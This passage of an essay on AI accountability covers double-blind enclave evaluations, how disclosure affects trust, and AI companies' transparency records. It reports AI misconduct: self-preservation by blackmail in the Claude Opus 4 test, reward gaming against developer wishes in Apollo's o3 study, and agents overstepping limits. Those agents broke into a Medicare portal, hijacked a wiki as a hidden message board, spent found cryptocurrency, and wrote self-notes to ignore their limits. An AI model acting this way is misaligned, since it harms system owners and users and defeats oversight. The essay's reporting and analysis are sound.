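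A company could also base access on how sensitive the information is instead of on who the evaluator is. METR sorts company data into four categories of rising sensitivity. The third includes results from private models and hidden chains of thought, and the fourth includes architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A rival could usually do much more with details of a training process than with an account of an accident. An accident investigator could therefore see all the incident records without seeing how the company trains its models, except where the training might have caused the accident.

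Evaluators could describe their access in a standard way, however much they get. The letter recommends AEF-1, a set of terms for independent evaluations, and cites early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. METR has promised that its report from inside Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations.

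An evaluator working at Tarn might write this disclosure: "Tarn invited us. We took no payment, but used free credits worth $50,000. We asked for the records of three training runs and received one. Tarn removed two figures from this report, one of which was important to our conclusions. We softened our summary at Tarn's request." None of this would help a rival, but readers would know to check the findings rather than rely on the summary, and not to assume that a good result for one training run applies to the other two.

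## Tests that keep both the model and the questions secret

Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret. When they test a model through the service that customers use, they send their questions to the company's computers. The questions can then get into the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and inflate its score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study as finding strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. A company can promise to delete the questions, but the evaluator can't confirm that it did.

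The evaluator could keep its questions private by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, which companies guard more closely than anything else. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). In a double-blind evaluation, the company sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted, to a sealed computer that neither side can look inside.

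### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by dozens of researchers from companies and universities, made an early case for tests of this kind. The researchers observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but that outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not aircraft makers' advertising.

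Brundage and colleagues suggested that encryption could let a company share a sensitive model with an auditor at less risk. They also urged industry to make specialised AI chips more secure, since these lacked security features that ordinary processors already had. But they warned that general claims, such as the claim that a model is safe, are harder to verify than narrow ones, and the public usually cares more about the general claims.

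Two of the report's authors, Miles Brundage and Andrew Trask, later worked on the double-blind pilot.

### How a sealed computer works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. iPhones keep face recognition data in one. Companies that rent cloud computers use larger enclaves to hide their data from the cloud provider.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a digital signature that no other chip can copy. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. Someone who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave shuts down.

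Users also need to know what the enclave will do with their data. In hardware attestation, the chip calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, a number that changes if anyone alters the software. Users compare this with the fingerprint of software they have already inspected, and send their data only if the two match.

This protects one customer from a cloud provider. Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to show how it can also protect two parties from each other. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads both balances, reports who is richer, and deletes everything. Each confirms that the enclave is running that program and then sends in their own balance.

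An AI company and an evaluator have a harder problem, because their programs may contain secrets too. The company's code can reveal how its model works, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it grades. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations from an approved list. A hidden line might multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but it couldn't open a network connection. A program checks that the hidden lines can't do anything forbidden, whereas readers of a redacted risk report have to take the company's word for what was removed.

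### The 2026 pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried the method on one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two organisations ran separate tests. AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage launched in January 2026 to develop audits of AI companies, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry group MLCommons. It chose them from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered topics such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, wrote its own questions to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful specifically in Singapore.

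The two sides submitted and approved code through PySyft, software supplied by the non-profit OpenMined. Each side can first give the other a fake version of its model or questions to write code against. Each then uploads its real material, reads the other's code with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve, and they agree beforehand who will get the result.

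The enclave was in Google's own cloud, on chips made by Intel and NVIDIA. AVERI encrypted its questions before sending them. The chips had to decrypt the questions to run the model, but did so only inside the protected memory. Only AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

| | Google DeepMind | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Questions and answers | No | Yes | No |
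| Results | Confidential report | Yes | No |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to MINT Research, which follows AI governance, AVERI's report to Google contained written findings and some small-scale measurements. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

The pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, in which neither side risked a secret. GPT-2, which anyone could download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and computation took only 71 seconds of that.

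Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the 2026 pilot more than computing did, and they cite NVIDIA measurements in which enclaves slowed its chips by less than 5%. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that better security doesn't settle how two parties agree on what the sealed computer should do, or what happens when it is wrong.

OpenMined and Google call Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a "frontier-class" model. That label is generous, because Google had described it as the cheapest and fastest model in its family and had put it on general sale more than a year before the pilot. It also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Nobody has yet shown that a group of enclaves can test a model that large without leaking anything, for instance through the timing of messages between chips.

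### What each side takes on faith

Both sides have to trust the chip makers. If Intel or NVIDIA lost control of its secret keys, a thief could make a fake enclave that looked genuine. Researchers have also broken into real enclaves, although Brundage and colleagues argue that doing so takes fairly extreme measures.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. An enclave should protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because Google uses private keys to build it. Some of Gemini's code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken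 too much work. Google told AVERI about this code, and AVERI accepted it.

The pilot protected the questions well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common kind, but much less well against a company determined to cheat. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a little too strong. Google had little reason to cheat on a test whose score nobody published. If a law or a large contract depended on the result, a company would have more reason to cheat, and evaluators should insist on an enclave in another company's cloud.

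The company also takes risks. It never sees the questions or answers, so it can't dispute a grade, and it may struggle to fix a fault it knows only from a summary.

Customers have to trust that the company sells the same model that it sent to the enclave. To let them check, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits* that the enclave calculate a fingerprint of the weights during the test and post it in a public log with the score. The company would then serve customers from enclaves that run only a model with the same fingerprint. The researchers built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It ran on ordinary processors and was about a hundred times slower than the same model on a graphics chip, though enclaves on newer chips should be far faster. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the company would need a new test after every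 update. The log would also have to cover the filters around the model, or the company could use stricter filters in the test than in the product it sells.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge them and point out bad ones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that about half of the benchmarks its researchers reviewed did not clearly define the abstract qualities, such as harmlessness, that they were meant to measure. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can at least publish its definitions, its grading rules and some sample questions that it doesn't plan to use in the test.

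Finally, the public has to trust that the company and the evaluator would publish a bad score. The method doesn't ensure this, because they choose who receives the result. They published no score from the pilot, which was reasonable for a first trial of the technology, but the public learned nothing new from it about how safe Gemini is. Companies and evaluators could agree before a test to publish the result whatever it is. The law may also force some disclosure. According to MINT Research, from 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

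### What an investigator on site can learn

A double-blind test measures how a finished model answers questions. AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argues that meaningful assurance also requires private information about the company as an organisation. An investigator inside the company can ask about things that questioning the model can't reveal, such as why managers released a model despite a warning, whether staff felt able to object, and which tests the company dropped.

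Training is also hard to judge from the finished model. MINT Research describes a July 2026 proposal by the evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo thinks a model's tendency to deceive its developers may peak partway through training and then become hidden before outsiders test the model. The company might cause this unintentionally if staff keep responding to alarming chains of thought by training the model on nicer-looking ones.

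Apollo has some evidence that a model's behaviour can shift during training. It tested copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier copy did what the grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 40% of the time. A later copy did so 87% of the time. An evaluator could run the same comparison in an enclave if the company supplied the copies, but the evaluator would have to know which ones to ask for. It would also need the company's records to learn what staff did when they noticed a problem.

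Outsiders can use encrypted methods to examine some training data. In a demonstration that OpenMined describes in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, outsiders searched a language model's private training data for information about three biological agents. The data's owner approved their code, ran it and returned the results. But a search of this kind misses problems that nobody thought to look for, which an investigator reading the files might find.

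Being on site doesn't help with this if the agreed scope excludes training, as it did when METR's researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

### A 2% failure rate

Suppose an evaluator tests Tarn's model in an enclave with 1,000 secret prompts that each ask for something harmful. The model refuses 980 and helps with 20, and Tarn announces a failure rate of 2%.

If the prompts are a random sample of some larger set, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000)), so the true rate for the larger set is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%. If a rival's model fails on 30 of another 1,000 prompts from the same set, Tarn can't safely claim to be better, because chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Halving the margin would take 4,000 prompts. The Decoder reports that only 16% of the benchmarks in one review used statistical tests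 to compare models.

Tarn's figure also leaves a good deal unproved, even if the enclave worked perfectly:

- **Persistent attackers.** If every new wording has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 35 wordings has about an even chance of getting through.
- **The worst subjects.** If 50 of the prompts concern biological weapons and all 20 failures are among them, the model fails on 40% of the requests that matter most.
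- **Grading.** If the graders overlooked a third of the harmful answers, the model really failed 30 times.
- **Behaviour outside tests.** A model that has never seen a question may still recognise it as a test. In a review of Google's safety report on a newer model, Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model recognises tests much more often than before, and that nobody is sure how much this affects the results.
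- **Long tasks.** A model that refuses harmful requests may still do damage nobody asked for when it works alone for hours with access to a customer's files.

The figure also doesn't show how many times Tarn took the test. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. Trask and colleagues cite this as an example of a company publishing only its top scorer. Suppose Tarn tests 27 versions of its model, each on a fresh set of 1,000 secret prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%. Their scores will differ by chance, and the best will probably be about 2%. Tarn could publish that score truthfully, with a valid attestation from the enclave. A public log of every run would show readers the other 26 scores.

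## Whether disclosing bad news earns or loses trust

Premise 4 is that checked disclosures, repeated over time, raise trust. This is easy to believe when the news is good, but an honest AI company will sometimes have to report that its model broke into somebody's computers or tried to deceive its users. If the public punishes companies for such reports, the companies will find reasons to stop making them.

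### What trust rests on

In 1995 the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people trust someone based on that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task in question, benevolence is wanting to help the people who rely on you beyond what profits you, and integrity is keeping to principles those people accept, such as telling the truth. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, note that risk researchers have arrived at much the same list. In surveys, people tend to rate industry well below doctors and scientists, especially on honesty and concern for the public.

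A single report can weaken one ground for trust and strengthen another. Suppose Tarn announces that its model deleted a customer's files. The failure of its controls counts against its ability, but admitting the failure counts in favour of its integrity. The announcement may raise trust among readers who had thought Tarn competent but sly, while those who already thought it honest but clumsy learn nothing new in its favour.

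The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. Well-placed trust means trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. In her view, more transparency doesn't necessarily produce it. Transparency reduces secrecy, but deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and publishing large numbers of documents can leave readers no better at telling which claims are true. People who know that everything they write will become public may also write more evasively. O'Neill wants audiences to be able to question and check what they hear.

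On her view, average trust is a poor measure of success. Suppose people rate a careful company and a careless one at 40 out of 100 each. If both publish polished reports and rise to 60, trust has gone up, but nobody has become better at choosing between them. If outside checks instead raise the careful company to 50 and lower the careless one to 20, average trust falls from 40 to 35, but people are much better informed about which company to trust.

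### Whether bad news weighs more than good

The best-known evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how much each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Some statements were good news, such as that the plant kept good records, and others were bad news, such as that its records were poor.

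Slovic's paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White report a reanalysis of all the answers, from 103 participants, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news scored −4.73 on average and good news 3.07. If these ratings added up, managers would need about three pieces of good news to make up for two pieces of bad.

Among the individual statements, finding no evidence that the plant had withheld information was one of the weakest reasons to trust it more, while covering up a problem, lying to the government and falsifying records were among the strongest reasons to trust it less. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant was the most effective way to build trust. If people feel the same about AI, a company might gain more trust by letting an outside body block a release than by publishing another long report.

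Later researchers asked whether Slovic's findings applied to bad news in general or only to nuclear power, which many people already disliked. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) surveyed people about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did, whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear survey, they also found bad news more informative than good news.

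Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain similar questions about genetically modified food. People with firm views mostly interpreted events to fit those views. But bad news still weighed more than good news among people in the middle, whom a company has the best chance of persuading.

The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared the two. In its new study of nuclear plants, a bad event changed trust by 1.55 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and a good event by only 0.83. A good policy and a bad policy had almost equal effects, at 1.69 and 1.68. For drug companies, good policies had more effect than bad ones. By analogy, Tarn should gain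 more trust from a rule that it always publishes its test results than from publishing one good result, if people believe it will keep the rule.

All these studies asked people to predict how their trust would change after imaginary events. People may not notice a real event, or may forget it within a week.

### Owning up before someone else does

Eiser and White also describe an experiment on openness in which participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant. In each, the managers had judged a situation dangerous or safe, had been right or wrong, and had been open about it or not. Trust rose by 0.22 points on average when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not.

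Trust fell by far the most when managers concealed a danger they had missed. It fell much less when they admitted that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion, which led to a toxic leak. A false alarm that managers were open about raised trust, and by more than a correct warning did. Eiser and White call the findings preliminary and doubt that people would forgive a string of false alarms.

The researchers told participants about every cover-up, but a company can hope that nobody will find out. If Tarn loses one point of trust by admitting a fault and four by being caught hiding it, a cynical manager will hide any fault that has less than a one in four chance of coming out. Outside evaluators, protected employees and legal duties to report raise that chance, so they can make honesty the better strategy even if readers' attitudes never change.

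In public relations research, "stealing thunder" means announcing your own bad news before somebody else does. *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure* found that consumers trusted a brand more, and were more willing to buy from it, when the brand revealed an incident itself than when a third party did. The advantage held when the brand had behaved immorally but not when its product had done harm. If this carries over to AI, disclosing first might help a company that has broken a promise but would do little for one whose model has hurt someone.

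Readers' suspicions also matter. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder (disclosing bad news before others do) worked on people who were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Many people who follow AI are very aware that such messages are meant to persuade. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises a candid report that OpenAI published in July 2026 about an internal model, which behaved so badly that the company took it offline for a time. OpenAI did not share the report on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. A frightening report can also sound like a boast about the model's power.

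More recent experiments test a different kind of disclosure, in which a writer or organisation admits to having used AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which such admissions consistently reduced trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested three levels of detail on 40 news readers. A one-line notice did not lower trust, but a detailed one did, even though about two thirds said they preferred detail. Readers also checked sources more often after either notice, most of all after the detailed one, and O'Neill would probably count that extra checking as a success.

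None of these experiments tests premise 4 directly, and no published study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI company's safety disclosures on trust in that company. A good study would describe the same incident to different people and vary only when the company reported it and who told the public. It would also include a careful company and a careless one, to test whether people could tell them apart.

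### Surveys of trust in AI companies

Surveys at least show how much trust companies start with. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least one in five therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, so sales figures are a poor guide to trust.

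In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed, which suggests that the public's doubts don't come simply from ignorance. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023, but "businesses" includes companies that only use AI, such as banks, as well as those that build it.

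These figures predate the incidents of 2026. In an August 2026 poll by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The poll was about AI in general, so it doesn't measure how people regard any particular company.

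Even surveys that ask about companies can fail to separate people's reasons for trusting or distrusting them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages three answers: how far people trust AI companies, whether they think the makers of language models put safety over profits, and whether they think the makers of an AI can control all its versions. Someone who considers the companies well-meaning but incompetent can get the same score as someone who considers them competent but greedy. An honest report of a failure might raise one person's trust and lower the other's, and the average would hide this.

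### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it tended to plead with its managers instead.

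News outlets reported that Anthropic's new model blackmailed engineers who tried to remove it. People who read only the headlines would not have learned that this happened in a test, with an invented engineer, affair and company. Sharon Goldman argued in Fortune that Anthropic's openness was the more important story. Supporters of disclosure also feared that rivals would learn to say less, since a company can avoid such headlines by not running the test or not publishing it.

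A month later Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%. Readers who had concluded in May that Claude was unusually dangerous were therefore wrong, because they had compared a company that reported the problem with companies that had said nothing about it.

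Anthropic openly warned of a danger before anyone was hurt, but it put the model on sale the same day. The managers in Eiser and White's example of a false alarm shut down operations when they gave their warning, so the experiment does not clearly predict a warmer reception for Anthropic. The company had reasons for the release, including its view that such behaviour was rare and hard to provoke in ordinary use, but readers could still fairly wonder how seriously it took its own warning.

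### The Medicare breach

During internal training and testing in June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the answer and broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in part in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), says the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files on the server. The model did not access individual patients' records.

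Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages later tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, which reflects on its ability to monitor its models. It knew for at least the remaining 29 days and did not tell the agency, which reflects on its benevolence and integrity.

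Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in reporting it, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he also complained that OpenAI had notified the government by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese conceded that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach and said investigators would look into that too.

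OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised on 28 September for the breach and the response. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites. He said it would have reported any such access within days, a hypothetical claim that was convenient to make while a rival was apologising.

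Kwon's lesson has a drawback, because early reports are more likely to be wrong. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A reader who sees only these two texts may suspect deceit when the review was only hurried or incomplete. A company that reports early should therefore say what it hasn't yet checked.

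OpenAI did become faster at disclosing hacks, telling the government of New South Wales about another one within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. It also said it would support a law requiring companies to disclose incidents.

### OpenAI's published cases

By then OpenAI had started to report its models' misbehaviour more regularly. On 16 September it released six cases and a framework for choosing future ones. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) puts the total a month later at 19. Most of the incidents dated from May or June. In one of the latest, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from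 a government website that had tried to block it. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

OpenAI published these cases under pressure. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company had learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The agents had used the wiki as a message board, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents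 after Hugging Face breach* (Global News).

That answer makes some sense for researchers, who learn little from a second example of a known problem, but much less for the owner of the wiki. The framework has the same weakness. It gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, so the tenth break-in of a familiar kind could rank below a new but harmless finding.

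The cases differ in what happened, how soon the public heard and who told it:

| Case | What happened | Who told the public | Time until the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in a fictional test | Anthropic | Published with the model |
| German wiki | Agents took over a real but dormant site | Reuters | Several months |
| Medicare portal | An agent broke into a government system | The prime minister | About three months |
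| Four cases added in October | They included a data grab and unauthorised spending | OpenAI | About four months |

Anthropic's case and the Medicare breach differ in every column, so nobody can tell how much of the anger in Australia came from the break-in, the delay or OpenAI's decision not to announce it. Albanese's complaints suggest that all three mattered, but any prime minister would probably have been angry about a hacked health portal, even if it had been reported promptly. The October cases show that a company can still face criticism for being late when it publishes bad news itself. OpenAI revealed those four cases on its own page, and Forlini's report still stressed that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them.

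The number 19 also doesn't show how rare such behaviour is. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of training and testing runs, but it chose which cases to publish and said that its first six were not a complete list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. A developer that publishes three cases may have safer models, or may have looked less hard. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that OpenAI's process "remains internal and voluntary", but he called it a step in the right direction and thought it could encourage other developers to do the same.

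### One report, several audiences

One of OpenAI's first six cases was about the notes an unreleased model wrote to itself so it could continue long tasks. In 27 of these notes, the model had inserted instructions unrelated to its work, including some to ignore its usual limits. One instruction read, "You do not answer to corporations or governments."

A researcher can use this report straight away by searching another model's notes for the same thing. A member of the public is more likely to remember the quotation and be alarmed. Neither reaction is unreasonable, but a survey that averaged their trust in OpenAI might show no change.

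Customers mostly want to know what a model will do to them. The system card for Claude Opus 4 also reported that, in some tests, the model contacted the authorities about a user's apparent wrongdoing. This angered some software developers more than the blackmail did. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, urged people to stop using Claude until Anthropic changed it, although Anthropic said the behaviour required unusual instructions and tools. Safety researchers could value the disclosure because it showed that the model might act against its user, which is also why customers disliked it.

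Employees are best placed to compare what a company says with what it does. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work was important in building their trust in the people who managed those risks. Frank internal reports may likewise build trust among an AI company's staff, but staff may lose trust if the public version leaves out something they know is important.

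Governments need to know quickly whether their systems are affected, and the right official needs to be told. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the flaw and offered supporting evidence, which was roughly what a security team needed. But nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

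## How partly open companies have fared

According to premise 2, a company gains more than it loses by publishing the information that outsiders need. Some of the gain is supposed to come through trust, which nobody has measured well for any single AI company. It is easier to find out how much the companies have disclosed, which promises they kept and how their businesses have done.

### Scores for disclosure

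The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its main model. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens once people use it. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its own practices. When a company didn't send one, they searched for the information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

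IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. At the other end, Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Four better-known companies have changed places over the years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
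| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The questions changed before the 2025 edition, so a company's rank is better evidence than how far its score fell. The order of the four in 2025 was the exact reverse of the 2023 order. Anthropic led even though it was the only one of the four that didn't submit its own report, and companies that did generally scored higher. Anthropic had disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI had, except for a reward scheme for people who find flaws in its AI and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

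But the four are in the middle of the table, along with Amazon. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a very good one. If so, premise 2 is true of a company's first few disclosures but stops being true well before the company reaches IBM's level. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before buying than people looking for a chatbot do.

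Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies disclose more about many of these topics.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company can earn the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one, and it earns nothing for excellent safeguards that it never describes.

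### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30), Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60%.

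A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publicly saying how. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But their promise to protect the weights did not require them to describe the protection, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that security may explain some of the silence, though they think companies could probably say more without harming themselves. Meta, one of the 11, released the weights of its main models, but the commitment also covered models it had not released.

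OpenAI therefore ranked first in one study and in the middle of another about a year later. The two studies measured different things, and the White House study used only evidence from before 2025, so it missed two of the best-known lapses, both from spring 2025.

### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. Whether this broke a promise depends on how one reads the White House commitments, which at first covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4 but not better than the best models on sale when it came out, including some of OpenAI's own.

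In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page showing its models' scores on tests such as resisting jailbreaks and not making things up. Readers can compare several models on the same tests without searching separate system cards. OpenAI still chooses the tests, and a score is useful only if the test can answer the question it was designed for. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer read the results of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests on biological risk for an earlier model, o1-preview, and couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Transformer also points out that OpenAI's testing failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a mistake that outside experts might have spotted.

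OpenAI also became more open in two ways. In August 2025 it released the weights of two language models for anyone to download, which it had not done since GPT-2. A year later it began publishing cases of its agents misbehaving, though only after Hugging Face and Reuters had exposed some of them.

None of this seems to have affected OpenAI's sales much. Press reports put its revenue at about $13 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

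### Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google's White House commitment covered "all new significant model public releases" but set no deadline for publishing. During those weeks, according to the publication Transformer, nobody outside the company knew whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

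OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, but it can argue that the model was too ordinary to need one. Google can hardly argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, was insignificant, but it can point to the card it published.

Google DeepMind still publishes a lot of science, though it reportedly holds back some generative AI papers for six months. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so its accounts can't show whether the late model card lost Gemini any customers. The lack of any visible loss is weak evidence against premise 2, because if customers don't punish a company for publishing late, they probably don't reward it much for publishing on time.

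### Meta

Meta gave away more than any of the others. It released the weights of its Llama models from 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this cost the company little because selling access to models was not its business. Many of the hardware makers in Henkel's studies released their Linux code for the same reason, since their customers were paying for the hardware.

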